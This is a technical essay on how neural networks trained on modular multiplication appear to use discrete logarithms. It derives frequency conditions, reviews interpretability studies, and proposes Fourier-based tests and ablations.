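Trained models can handle zero. Mallinar and colleagues trained two-layer quadratic networks on half of the full multiplication table modulo 61, in which 121 of the 3,721 pairs contain a zero. The networks reached 100 percent accuracy on the other half, so they must have multiplied by zero correctly. Kernel machines, which have no trainable hidden units, also reached 100 percent after an iterative procedure adjusted how they weighted their inputs.

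There is little evidence about how networks handle zero. Mallinar and colleagues examined feature matrices, which measure how strongly a model ties each input residue to every other. In the blocks that pair the first input with the second, they say the row and column for zero are all zeros, because any integer times zero is zero. They mention this only to explain why they reordered just the other rows and columns, and they report no measurement of it.

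The remark is consistent with a solution that keeps zero separate from the waves, but it does not identify a particular one. In a quadratic network, each entry of such a block is the sum, over all hidden units, of the product of the unit's weights for the two residues. With the weights from *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, the row and column for zero contain only zeros except in the corner, where the zero unit contributes 1 · 1 = 1. If the two inputs had separate zero units, the corner would also be 0, so the exact value of that entry would help distinguish the two designs.

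An empty row also doesn't mean that all the weights for zero are 0. The networks had no biases (constants added to a hidden unit's input or to a logit), so if those weights were all 0, every candidate would get a logit of 0 on 0 × 0. To get that pair right other than by a tie-break, a network needs at least one hidden unit that responds to zero.

Chen and colleagues also kept zero in the data. They trained transformers on 30 percent of the full table for the prime 113 and for three composite moduli, and concentrated on 165. They grouped residues by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. For a prime, this gives two classes, one with only zero and one with everything else. They proposed that the network first computes which class the product belongs to and then uses characters to find the right member of that class.

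Zero is the only member of its class, so the character score is the same for every pair of inputs, and the decision depends entirely on the first step. As evidence for that step, Chen and colleagues report attention patterns that change at class boundaries, but they call this evidence correlational. Their tables of frequencies and of logit fits both omit zero's class, so the tables do not show how the network encodes zero.

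I found no closer study of zero in trained networks. An easy first test for a quadratic network would be to compare the logit for 0 on the pair 0 × 0 with its value on pairs that contain exactly one zero. A ratio near 4 would point to a single zero unit, a ratio near 2 to separate zero units, and a ratio near 1 to either the two-unit correction or a default answer. Nonzero pairs would distinguish the last two, because the logit for 0 on those pairs is 0 with the two-unit correction and ½ with the default answer.

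## Which frequencies the network needs

The exact weights use every frequency from 0 to p−2, but trained transformers use only a few. Nguyen's network for multiplication modulo 113 had four strong frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56) in the weights that encode its inputs. Across ten primes from 59 to 113, such networks had four to seven strong frequencies.

A small set of frequencies must give the right answer a higher score than every other candidate, with a lead large enough that noise doesn't erase it. Whether there is any lead depends only on which factors the frequencies share with p−1.

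### Waves that repeat too early

In addition modulo a prime p, any nonzero frequency can tell all the residues apart. Two residues that differ by d get the same value from a wave of frequency k only if kd is a multiple of p. A prime divides a product only if it divides one of the factors, and k is smaller than p, so d itself must be a multiple of p. (The value here is the point on the unit circle, which means the cosine and the sine together. A cosine alone has the same height on both sides of its peak.)

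Multiplication modulo p has a cycle of length p−1, which is even, and therefore composite, for every prime p above 3, so a wave can repeat before the cycle is complete. For p = 113, the cycle has 112 positions, and a wave of frequency 8 repeats every 14 positions, so eight residues share each of its values. In general, h residues share each value of a wave of frequency k, where h is the greatest common factor of k and p−1.

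Frequencies k and p−1−k give the same cosine, so for p = 113 we need only consider frequencies 1 to 56. Of these, 24 have no factor in common with 112, and each of those 24 is enough by itself to distinguish all nonzero residues.

A set of frequencies can identify the correct answer even when no single frequency in it can. In the example 4 × 5 modulo 7, frequencies 2 and 3 each left a tie, but 6 was the only candidate in both ties.

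### The common-factor condition

A set of frequencies separates all nonzero residues exactly when no number greater than 1 divides p−1 and every frequency in the set.

To prove this, write n for p−1 and h for the greatest common factor of n and all the frequencies. Two residues whose logarithms differ by d get the same value at frequency k exactly when kd is a multiple of n.

Suppose first that h is greater than 1, and take d = n/h. This d is smaller than n, so the two residues are different. But kd equals (k/h) · n, which is a multiple of n for every k in the set. Every wave therefore has the same value at both residues, so the set fails to distinguish them.

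Now suppose that h is 1. By Bézout's identity, there are whole numbers u₁, ..., uₘ and v for which

u₁k₁ + ... + uₘkₘ + vn = 1.

If every wave has the same value at two residues, each kᵢd is a multiple of n. Multiplying the equation by d then makes every term on the left a multiple of n, so d is a multiple of n too, and the two residues are the same.

The same condition decides whether the right answer alone has the highest score. If all the waves have positive amplitudes, a candidate reaches the maximum only when every cosine is 1, that is, when every kd is a multiple of n. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) give a version for groups in general. They replace characters with representations, which assign a matrix to each element. The right answer is then the only maximum if different elements always get different matrices.

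Because p−1 is even, every working set must contain at least one odd frequency. This gives a quick check on any network that supposedly multiplies with discrete logarithms. Nguyen gives the number of strong frequencies for the other primes but does not list them, so readers can check only the set 2, 8, 47 and 56 from the published results.

The condition does not depend on the choice of primitive root. Changing the root multiplies every frequency by a number that has no factor in common with p−1, so each frequency still shares the same factors with p−1. With 3³¹ as the primitive root instead of 3, Nguyen's four frequencies become 50, 24, 1 and 56.

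### The quadratic character

Only frequency 56 kept its number, and the same happens to k = (p−1)/2 for any prime. At this frequency the wave alternates between 1 and −1 in log order:

χ(x) = (−1)^(log_g x).

x is a square exactly when its logarithm is even, because g^(2m) is the square of g^m. Number theorists call this wave the quadratic character. Modulo 7, it is the character with k = 3, and the squares are 1, 2 and 4.

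By itself, the quadratic character is nearly useless for multiplication. It shows only whether the product is a square, which modulo 113 leaves 56 candidates tied. But its sine is 0 at every position, so it needs only one dimension in the network's internal representation, while other frequencies need two.

The quadratic character distinguishes x from −x for some primes but not others. The residue −1 has the logarithm (p−1)/2, since it is the only residue other than 1 whose square is 1. Modulo 7 this logarithm is 3, which is odd, so −1 is not a square and the quadratic character has opposite signs for x and −x. Modulo 113 the logarithm is 56, which is even, so −1 is a square and the two signs agree. In general, χₖ(−1) = (−1)^k, so frequency k distinguishes x from −x exactly when k is odd.

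### The set 2, 8, 47 and 56

| Frequency | Greatest common factor with 112 | Different values | Residues sharing each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 56 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| 47 | 1 | 112 | 1 |
| 56 | 56 | 2 | 56 |

Frequency 47 satisfies the condition on its own. The other three frequencies are all even, so each of their waves has the same value for x and −x, and the three together do not satisfy the condition.

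The network's four frequencies work because the numbers 2, 8, 47, 56 and 112 have no common factor greater than 1. Nguyen instead attributes the network's success to the frequencies being incommensurate, which would mean that their ratios are irrational. But the frequencies are whole numbers, so their ratios are rational; for example, 8 is four times 2. Incommensurate waves would also fail, because they could not all return to their starting points after 112 steps.

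The other three frequencies do increase the margin. If all four waves have amplitude 1, a candidate whose logarithm differs from the right one by d gets the score

S(d) = cos(2π · 2d/112) + cos(2π · 8d/112) + cos(2π · 47d/112) + cos(2π · 56d/112).

The right answer gets S(0) = 4. For an odd d, the last cosine is −1, so the score is at most 2. Any close rival must therefore have an even d, and the closest are at d = 2 and d = −2:

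S(2) = 0.975 + 0.623 + 0.532 + 1 = 3.130.

The correct logit exceeds those of its closest rivals, at d = ±2, by 0.870, or about 22 percent of the correct logit. Since 3² is 9, these rivals of a product c are 9c and c/9 modulo 113. The next highest scores are 2.821 at d = ±12 and 2.707 at d = ±14. These figures assume equal amplitudes, but a trained network may weight its frequencies differently.

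Here is what happens to the scores when one frequency is missing.

| Frequency removed | Correct logit | Runner-up | Margin | Runner-up's log difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3.130 | 0.870 | ±2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.707 | 0.293 | ±14 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.775 | 0.225 | ±50 |
| 56 | 3 | 2.770 | 0.230 | ±55 |
| 47 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 56 |

The row for 56 shows what the quadratic character contributes. Without it, the highest-scoring wrong answers have discrete logs that differ from the right answer's by ±55. Because this difference is odd, adding the character lowers their scores by 1, while it raises the right answer's score by 1.

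Chughtai and colleagues studied a network with a similar combination. It learned to compose permutations of five objects, and its logits depended mainly on two representations. One uses 4 × 4 matrices and is enough on its own to identify every permutation. The other, the sign, is 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. Under the first representation, the wrong answers closest to the right one differ from it by a single swap, which always reverses the sign. So a two-valued wave can be useful even when another part of the network already distinguishes every answer.

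### A prediction about frequency 47

The condition gives a prediction that can be tested by ablation, which means removing part of a trained network and measuring the effect. If Nguyen's network uses these four frequencies as described, removing frequency 47 should cap its accuracy near 50 percent.

If only even frequencies remain, x and −x have identical input weights. The network must then give the same answer for (a, b) and (−a, b), although the correct answers are ab and −ab. It can be right on at most one of the two pairs, so its accuracy over all pairs of nonzero inputs cannot exceed 50 percent, whatever the later layers do.

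The network's mistakes should also be the negatives of the correct answers modulo 113. For 4 × 5, it should answer either 20 or 93, which is −20 modulo 113. Removing frequency 2, 8 or 56 instead would reduce the margin but leave the right answer ahead, so this should do less damage, though noise could still cause errors.

The input weights may contain small components at other odd frequencies, which could keep accuracy above 50 percent after frequency 47 is removed. A stricter test would remove all the odd frequencies at once.

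Nobody seems to have tested this. Nguyen reports no frequency ablation, and Chen and colleagues, who also trained a transformer modulo 113, leave ablations to future work. The closest experiment is on addition modulo 91, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. Deleting all four hidden units of a group with main frequency 42 hardly changed the accuracy. This fits the condition, since the network also had frequencies 8 and 25, neither of which shares a factor with 91. But it is only weak support, because the separation did not depend on the deleted frequency.

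### Few frequencies or many

Adding Nguyen's frequencies one at a time, starting with 47, shows what each one costs and gains.

| Frequencies | Dimensions | Correct logit | Runner-up | Margin as share of correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 2 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.2% |
| 2, 47 | 4 | 2 | 1.869 | 6.6% |
| 2, 8, 47 | 6 | 3 | 2.770 | 7.7% |
| 2, 8, 47, 56 | 7 | 4 | 3.130 | 21.7% |
| All from 1 to 56 | 111 | 56 | 0 | 100% |

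A single frequency is enough in principle, but its margin is so small that slight noise would produce wrong answers. The full set has the largest margin but needs 111 dimensions, while four frequencies need only seven.

With the six evenly spaced phase pairs from the example modulo 7, a quadratic network needs only 24 hidden units for these four frequencies, compared with 336 for all 56. But with random phases, four frequencies need more hidden units than the full set to be equally reliable, because their margin is smaller.

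Frequencies chosen at random usually satisfy the common-factor condition. For p = 113, the condition fails for 26 percent of all sets of two different frequencies, 5.6 percent of sets of four and 0.5 percent of sets of seven. A good margin requires a few more frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* estimates that, for a cycle of length n, slightly more than ln n random frequencies give a margin of at least 16 percent with a probability of one half. For n = 112, this is five frequencies, and a probability of 99 percent requires nine. The derivation uses rough approximations, so these numbers are only a guide. Nguyen's set of four frequencies does a little better, with a margin of 22 percent.

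Experiments on addition also suggest that the margin determines how many frequencies a network needs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) took networks that add modulo 31 and kept only their strongest input frequencies. Networks trained by backpropagation needed 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95 percent of their full test accuracy. Since 31 is prime, any one of these frequencies separates all the residues, so the others most likely serve to increase the margin.

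Transformers use only a few frequencies, and a lack of space does not explain why. Nguyen's network represents each residue with 128 numbers, enough for the 111 dimensions of the full set of frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* found that networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn nearly all frequencies when they add. The number falls to a handful if the networks have either more layers or a trainable embedding, which is a first layer that turns each residue into a list of numbers. The paper does not establish the cause.

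It also has results for addition modulo 66, which is the same task as multiplying nonzero residues modulo 67. Frequency 33 corresponds to the quadratic character, and frequency 22 to a character with only three values. The networks favored some frequencies that share a factor with 66, and used far fewer hidden units for 22 or 33 than for other frequencies. But over 100,000 training runs on addition modulo 91, which is also composite, all frequencies appeared about equally often.

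## How to look for discrete logarithms in a trained network

The test that found Nguyen's four frequencies needs only the trained network and a table of discrete logarithms. If the network has learned waves in the logarithm, its weights look irregular when the residues are in their usual order, but sorting the residues by their discrete logarithms turns the weights into ordinary waves. A Fourier transform then shows each wave as a single peak.

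### The procedure

1. Take weights that belong to single residues. In a two-layer network, these are the first-layer weights of each hidden unit. In a transformer, they are the embedding, which has one row per residue.
2. Drop the entry for zero.
3. Put the other entries in log order, so that position e holds the entry for g^e modulo p.
4. Apply the discrete Fourier transform over these p−1 positions. For each frequency k from 1 to (p−1)/2, square the cosine and sine coefficients and add them. The result is the energy at k. For an embedding, add the energies of all columns.
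5. Measure how much of the energy sits at a few frequencies.
6. Run the network on all (p−1)² pairs of nonzero inputs. For each hidden unit, arrange its outputs in a grid with both inputs in log order, apply the two-dimensional transform, and find the frequency with the most energy.
7. Repeat the measurements with the residues in other orders.

A hidden unit modulo 7 might have weights 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1 for the residues 1 to 6. In log order (1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5), the weights are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, which is one period of a cosine, so all the energy is at frequency 1. An ordinary Fourier transform of the unsorted weights, with period 7, puts 10, 24 and 66 percent of the energy at frequencies 1, 2 and 3.

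Step 4 combines cosine and sine because the phase of a wave determines how its energy divides between them, and the phase is arbitrary. With a complex transform, the equivalent is to add the energies at k and p−1−k, which are always equal for real weights. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) reports that if they are not added, rounding errors of around 10⁻¹⁴ determine which of the two frequencies counts as the strongest. In a synthetic layer for a cyclic group of 72 elements, where all hidden units had the same frequency, this lowered a score for agreement between units from 1.00 to 0.52.

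The columns of an embedding have no individual meaning, since the next layer can undo any rotation of the embedding's dimensions. A single column may therefore mix several frequencies even in a network with a clean solution. Rotation doesn't change the power at each frequency summed over all columns. It makes sense to examine hidden units one at a time, however, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately.

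An embedding without waves does not rule out discrete logarithms, which is one reason for step 6. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) froze the embedding at its random initial values and trained only the rest of the network. The network still learned to add, subtract and multiply, and the Fourier patterns appeared in the output weights instead.

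Any primitive root works in step 3, because changing the root only reorders the frequencies. The peaks move but keep their heights, and measures of concentration don't depend on position. So it doesn't matter that Mallinar and colleagues used 2 as the root for p = 61 while Nguyen used 3 for p = 113. The root matters only when someone compares the frequencies of two networks for the same prime.

### Measures of concentration

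Write s_k for the share of the total energy at frequency k, leaving out frequency 0. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is the sum of the squared shares:

IPR = Σₖ s_k².

It is 1 if one frequency has all the energy and 1/n if n frequencies have equal amounts. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* writes it as the fourth power of a ratio of two norms, which comes to the same thing. The paper gives a value of 1 for its exact weights, and this is correct only for a one-sided spectrum, in which k and p−1−k count as one frequency. A two-sided spectrum shows two equal peaks for a pure cosine and gives ½. (For the input weights in multiplication, the paper prints different norms and a different power. This looks like a misprint, since its formulas for addition and for the output weights agree with the one above.)

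Nguyen also reports an inverse participation ratio, but his appears to be the reciprocal, 1/Σ s_k², which behaves like a count of active frequencies. He gives no formula, but his values are 52.7 in integer order and 4.1 in log order, and no sum of squared shares can exceed 1. His Gini coefficient of 0.071 in integer order supports this reading, because it implies a reciprocal of about 52.7 if the sizes of the 56 frequencies vary roughly like a normal distribution. In the convention of Doshi and colleagues, his two values would be 0.019 and 0.24.

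The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, treats the frequencies as people and their sizes as incomes. With the sizes sorted from smallest to largest as x₁, ..., xₙ, it is

G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σᵢ xᵢ).

This measure is 0 when all the frequencies have equal size and 1 − 1/n when only one has a nonzero size. For p = 113, which has 56 frequencies, the measures compare as follows.

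| Spectrum | Largest share | IPR | Reciprocal of IPR | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frequency | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Four equal frequencies | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.93 |
| One list of random weights | about 0.08 | about 0.035 | about 28 | about 0.29 |
| All 56 equal | 0.018 | 0.018 | 56 | 0 |

In random weights, chance makes some frequencies stronger than others. Adding up many columns evens out these differences, so the spectrum of a random embedding with 128 columns has a Gini coefficient of only about 0.025.

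Nguyen computes the Gini coefficient from the sizes of the coefficients, not from their squares, so even a weak background lowers it a lot. Four equal peaks with no background would give 0.93. If the other 52 frequencies each have slightly over 4 percent of a peak's size, the Gini coefficient falls to about 0.58, which is the value he found in log order. This background has only about 2 percent of the energy, so the reciprocal of the IPR stays close to 4.

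The result also depends on whether the measure is applied to one hidden unit or to the whole network. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* computes the IPR for each of a unit's three weight lists and averages the three values. Its exact weights score 1 because each hidden unit has a single frequency. But the units cover all the frequencies evenly, so their combined log-order spectrum is flat. A test for sparsity in the whole network would reject these weights even though they were built from discrete logarithms.

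### Hidden units on the grid

The usual measure of a hidden unit's outputs on the full grid is the largest share of energy at one frequency k. I count as energy at k every component whose frequency along each axis is 0 or k, except the constant. Nguyen calls a unit single-frequency if this share exceeds 85 percent. That threshold suits his ReLU network but would be too strict for a quadratic one.

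With the exact weights, squaring produces two waves of full height, cos(X + Y) and cos(X − Y), and two of half height, cos 2X and cos 2Y. A wave's energy is proportional to its squared height, so the full-height waves have 2 units of energy in total and the half-height waves have ½. The half-height waves have frequency 2k, so the share at k is 2/2.5, or 80 percent, and even a perfect quadratic unit fails the 85 percent test. If ReLU replaces squaring, the share for the same input is about 96 percent, mostly because ReLU lets part of the original waves cos X and cos Y through.

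Sivasankar reduces the grid to a list by averaging a hidden unit's output over all pairs with the same product. For an exact quadratic unit, the averaging removes every wave except cos(X + Y), so the list in log order is a pure wave of frequency k. Sivasankar then counts how many units share the same strongest frequency. This works for a network with a few dominant frequencies, but it would give a score near 0 for exact weights that use all frequencies equally. A low score can also mean that the waves have not formed yet, that the order is wrong, or that the averaging has canceled the unit's output.

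### Circulant deviation

Mallinar and colleagues look at the block of their feature matrix that pairs the first input with the second. In a quadratic network, each entry is a sum of products of two weights, with one product per hidden unit. If the weights are waves in the logarithm, each product splits into a wave in log a + log b and a wave in log a − log b. When the rows and columns are sorted by logarithm, the wave in the sum is constant along every anti-diagonal, and the wave in the difference is constant along every diagonal. The diagonals wrap around at the edges.

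A matrix is called circulant if each of its wrapped diagonals is constant. The circulant deviation is the sum of squared differences between each entry and the mean of its wrapped diagonal, divided by the sum of all squared entries. It is 0 for an exactly circulant matrix and almost 1 for random noise. Changing the primitive root rearranges the diagonals but keeps the same entries together on each one, so the deviation stays the same.

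The measure also works for networks that use many frequencies. But a block whose entries are all equal has a deviation of 0 in any order, so Mallinar and colleagues exclude such degenerate cases from their claim. They also count matrices with constant anti-diagonals as circulant, and their printed formula, which shifts each row to the right, lines up only the anti-diagonals. It is therefore safest to try shifting the rows in both directions.

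The exact weights with random phases are also hard to identify this way, because the waves in the sum and the difference are about equally strong in their block, so the deviation is about ½ in either direction. With the six evenly spaced phase pairs from the example 4 × 5 modulo 7, both kinds of wave cancel and the block is empty. A deviation near 0 is therefore good evidence for log order if the block isn't trivial, but a network can multiply by discrete logarithms without having a deviation near 0.

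### Why the waves disappear in integer order

Weights that make a perfect wave in log order show no peak in integer order. The reason is a classical result about Gauss sums, which combine a multiplicative character with an ordinary wave. For a character χ and an ordinary frequency m, define

S(m) = χ(1)ζ^m + χ(2)ζ^(2m) + ... + χ(p−1)ζ^((p−1)m), with ζ = e^(2πi/p).

S(m) is, up to the sign of m, the ordinary Fourier transform of χ, where χ has period p and χ(0) = 0. If χ is not the constant character, the magnitude of S(m) is √p for every m from 1 to p−1.

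The proof starts with a substitution. For a nonzero m, let y = mx. As x runs through the nonzero residues, so does y. Since x = m⁻¹y, the value χ(x) equals χ(m)⁻¹χ(y). The factor χ(m)⁻¹ is the same in every term, so

S(m) = χ(m)⁻¹ · S(1).

χ(m)⁻¹ lies on the unit circle, so multiplying by it changes the phase but not the magnitude. All nonzero ordinary frequencies therefore have the same magnitude.

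At m = 0, the sum is χ(1) + ... + χ(p−1). These values are evenly spaced around the circle (they may go around more than once), so they add up to 0.

Parseval's identity gives the common magnitude. The squared magnitudes of all p Fourier coefficients add up to p times the sum of the squared magnitudes of the original values. Of those values, p−1 have magnitude 1 and the other is zero, so the total is p(p−1). The coefficient at m = 0 is zero and the other p−1 coefficients have equal magnitude, so each has a squared magnitude of p.

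We can check this on the quadratic character modulo 7. For x = 1 to 6 its values are 1, 1, −1, 1, −1 and −1. The values at x and 7−x are opposite, so the cosines cancel and only sines remain:

S(m) = i · [2 sin(2πm/7) + 2 sin(4πm/7) − 2 sin(6πm/7)].

| m | 2 sin(2πm/7) | 2 sin(4πm/7) | −2 sin(6πm/7) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.564 | 1.950 | −0.868 | 2.646 |
| 2 | 1.950 | −0.868 | 1.564 | 2.646 |
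| 3 | 0.868 | −1.564 | −1.950 | −2.646 |

The square root of 7 is 2.646. Each row has the same three numbers in a different order, and the sign changes at m = 3 because χ(3) is −1. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 have the same magnitudes as 3, 2 and 1.

The weights of a real hidden unit are a cosine of the logarithm, which combines χ with its complex conjugate. The two can reinforce or weaken each other, so the coefficients of the unit's integer-order spectrum vary between 0 and √p as a wave in log_g m. Their energy is still spread over all the ordinary frequencies. For most values of k, the IPR in integer order is about 1.5 divided by the number of frequencies, compared with about 2 divided by that number for random weights, so a perfect logarithmic wave looks slightly flatter than random noise.

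An embedding has an exactly flat spectrum if it stores the cosine and sine of each logarithmic wave at equal strength in two perpendicular directions, because the variations then cancel.

### Cosines for even frequencies, sines for odd ones

The integer-order spectrum still gives one clue about the frequencies in log order, namely whether they are even or odd. Since χₖ(−1) = (−1)^k, replacing x with −x leaves a wave of even frequency unchanged and reverses the sign of a wave of odd frequency.

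In integer order, a character contains only cosines if k is even, because its values at x and p−x are equal, and only sines if k is odd, because those values are opposite. The same holds for a real wave with any phase. The hidden unit in the example modulo 7 had frequency 1, so its weights 1, −0.5 and 0.5 for the residues 1, 2 and 3 reappear with the opposite sign at 6, 5 and 4.

A quick preliminary check needs no logarithms. In a clean solution, each hidden unit's weights at x and −x should be either equal for every x or opposite for every x. Passing this check doesn't establish that the network uses discrete logarithms, since many other lists of weights have the same symmetry.

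### What "all frequencies" meant

Furuta and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and various polynomials modulo 97, using 30 percent of the table for training in most runs. They wanted to know whether each operation produces its own pattern in the Fourier spectrum. For multiplication, they reported that the network uses all frequencies about equally, with a bias toward cosines, in both the embedding and the map from hidden units to logits. Only a few frequencies were strong for addition.

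In their published code, the measurement keeps the residues in integer order, includes zero, and uses waves of period 97. Unlike Nguyen's test, it also keeps the sizes of the cosine and sine coefficients separate.

Two measures summarize the spectra. Fourier Frequency Density is the fraction of coefficients that are more than half as large as the largest of their kind (cosine or sine). It fell during training for addition but stayed at 1.0 for multiplication. Fourier Coefficient Ratio divides the smaller of the cosine and sine coefficients at each frequency by the larger, then averages over the frequencies. For multiplication, it fell as test accuracy rose.

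A network that multiplies with discrete logarithms should show this pattern. If its embedding stores each wave as an equal and perpendicular pair, the cosines all have one size and the sines another, so the density is exactly 1. The ratio then depends on the energy at odd k relative to the energy at even k. With equal energy at the frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56, for example, the cosines would have three times the energy of the sines, and the ratio would be √(1/3), or about 0.58.

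The ratio is therefore a poor general measure of progress in learning to multiply. It falls only if the network uses even frequencies more than odd ones, or the reverse. A network that used both equally would multiply just as well, but its ratio would stay near 1.

Gauss sums do not explain why the bias was toward cosines. Even and odd frequencies are about equally numerous, so a random choice would favor sines about as often. Furuta and colleagues averaged only three runs per task, but they describe similar patterns modulo 59 and 113, which makes pure chance less likely. Zero contributes only to the cosines, because a spike at x = 0 has no sine component. But if its embedding row is about as long as the others, it adds only about 1/97 as much energy as they do together. To match them, it would have to be about ten times as long. I don't know of an explanation for the preference.

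Some of Furuta and colleagues' other results also fit. A network can compute ab + a + b by multiplying shifted inputs, because the expression equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1. A shift by 1 leaves the overall size of each ordinary frequency unchanged but mixes its cosine and sine. Furuta and colleagues saw many frequencies for this task too, now with sine components. For sums of powers aⁿ + bⁿ, the ratio they measured fell further when n was even. For even n, a and −a have the same nth power, so the embedding can treat them alike.

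They also transplanted parts between networks. Networks with a frozen embedding from an addition network failed to learn multiplication, and the reverse transplant also failed. But a frozen transformer body from either task sped up learning of the other. They concluded that the two tasks need different representations but may share an algorithm. We would expect this if the embedding holds the table of logarithms and the rest of the network adds. They did not attempt a full interpretation of multiplication.

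Nguyen replied in 2026 that the dense spectrum is an artifact of the basis. In a transformer of nearly the same design, trained modulo 113, he found a flat spectrum in integer order and a few sharp peaks in log order. I think he is right about the main point. Furuta and colleagues measured the spectrum correctly, but multiplicative characters spread over all ordinary frequencies, so a dense spectrum is no evidence that multiplication needs a more complicated algorithm than addition. Nguyen did not reanalyze their networks, so for those the explanation depends on the Gauss sums and the similarity of the setup.

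Nguyen also says, wrongly, that Doshi and colleagues used the additive transform. Two years before Nguyen's paper, *Grokking Modular Polynomials* removed zero and reordered the weights by powers of g before applying the Fourier transform. The confusion may come from the word "dense." The exact weights use all frequencies, even in log order, but each hidden unit uses only one.

Nguyen's integer-order transform also differs from that of Furuta and colleagues in having period 112, although the residues modulo 113 repeat after 113 steps. The quadratic character modulo 7 is a small example of this effect.

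| Order and period | Share at 1 | Share at 2 | Share at 3 | IPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log order, period 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integer order, period 7 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Integer order, period 6 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

With period p−1, the result about √p no longer holds exactly, and cosines and sines no longer separate even frequencies from odd ones. The spectrum for a large prime is still spread out, as Nguyen's Gini coefficient of 0.071 shows. Nguyen's use of period p−1 is reasonable as a control because both spectra then use the same 112 weights and the same transform, and only the order of the weights differs. Sivasankar also uses period p−1 for integer order. However, reproducing the spectrum that Furuta and colleagues saw requires period p.

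### Controls

A sharp peak in log order could have other causes than a learned algorithm, so the test needs comparisons.

Comparing log order with random orders rules out that just any reordering would sharpen the spectrum. If a hidden unit's weights are a pure logarithmic wave modulo 97, the IPR is 1 in log order and typically around 0.04 in a random order. Using only integer order for comparison is slightly unfair, because a character's spectrum is flatter in integer order than in a typical random order.

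Some measures stay fairly high even in the wrong order. Sivasankar built a synthetic layer modulo 97 in which every unit had the same frequency and a random phase. The score for agreement between units was 1.00 in log order, but in random orders its median was 0.40 and its maximum 0.57. Some agreement remains because all the units combine the same two waves, and a random order scrambles both waves in the same way. Sivasankar therefore averaged the scores over 20 random orders instead of assuming that the wrong order gives 0.

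An untrained network shows how much of a score comes from the architecture and the measure. If embeddings start as independent random numbers, the expected score is the same in every order. But when Sivasankar tested 200 untrained networks with a measure that averages activations by product, they already scored higher in log order, probably because the averaging itself uses multiplication. A fair comparison between orders therefore uses how far each score rises above its own untrained level. Random noise is not an adequate substitute for untrained networks. In a related task, combining permutations of five objects, 5 percent of untrained networks scored above 0.40, while 5 percent of pure noise samples scored above 0.08.

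*Grokking Modular Polynomials* makes a similar comparison with weights, by plotting the distribution of the IPR before and after training.

A network trained on addition is another useful control for checking that log order doesn't sharpen the spectrum of every trained network. Log order should blur this network's spectrum, because Gauss sums also spread an ordinary wave over all the multiplicative characters. Xu (2026) tested this modulo 97 in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, by finding the directions in which the weights changed most during training and measuring how strongly a small step along each one disturbed the network's internal state for different inputs. Log order raised the strongest frequency's share by up to 5.9 times for multiplication, but reduced it to between 20 and 30 percent of its earlier value for addition.

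These comparisons do not rule out that the waves are a by-product the network does not use. To test this, one can put the rows of the embedding in log order, subtract the cosine and sine components at the frequencies found, return the rows to their original order, and measure the accuracy. If the network depends on these waves, accuracy should fall much further than it does after removing the same number of weak frequencies.

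The opposite experiment keeps only the frequencies found and removes the rest, to test whether those frequencies are sufficient. Furuta and colleagues ran both experiments on the logits of addition and subtraction networks, using methods from Nanda and colleagues, but did not run them on multiplication networks. For addition, keeping only the strongest frequencies gave a lower loss than the full logits, and removing them raised the loss to 5.4, worse than random guessing (4.6). For subtraction, removing the strongest frequencies raised the loss to about 22. Keeping only those frequencies also raised it, from about 0.0000001 to 0.7, so the network also depended on parts of the logits that had looked unimportant in the spectrum.

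For multiplication, both experiments have to use log-order frequencies. When p = 97, each log-order wave is spread over 48 frequencies in integer order. Removing one of those frequencies takes away only about 2 percent of the wave's energy on average, so it should have little effect even if the network depends on the wave completely.

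## What trained networks have been found to do

Five groups have examined trained models with the residues sorted by discrete logarithm, and all found signs of discrete logarithms in the models. The evidence is mostly correlational. It shows that a model contains periodic functions of the logarithm, but not how removing them affects its answers.

| Study | Model | Prime | Share of pairs used for training |
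|---|---|---|---|
| *Grokking Modular Polynomials* | Two-layer quadratic network, 500 hidden units | 97 | 50% |
| Mallinar and colleagues | Two-layer quadratic network, 1,024 hidden units, and a kernel machine | 61 | 50% (network) |
| Nguyen | One-layer transformer with ReLU | 113, without zero | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same kind of transformer | 113 | 30% |
| Xu | Two-layer transformer with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | 97 | 50% |

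### Waves in single hidden units

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* compares its exact weights with those of a network that learned from examples. Doshi and colleagues trained this network with the Adam optimizer, a learning rate of 0.005 and a strong weight decay of 5.0. It first memorized the half of the table it was trained on and generalized later. When its weights were ordered by discrete logarithm, their average inverse participation ratio (IPR), which would be 1 for a pure wave, rose throughout training. The paper shows this rise in a curve and a pair of histograms but does not give a final average.

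A network is unlikely to get a high IPR in log order by accident, because log order spreads an ordinary wave over many frequencies. But the IPR is computed separately for each of a hidden unit's three weight lists, so it does not test whether they fit together. A unit with frequencies 5, 11 and 20 in its three lists would score a perfect 1 without favoring the right answer. The network's accuracy makes such mismatches unlikely. A direct check would compare each unit's output phase with the sum of its input phases, but none of the five studies reports this check for multiplication.

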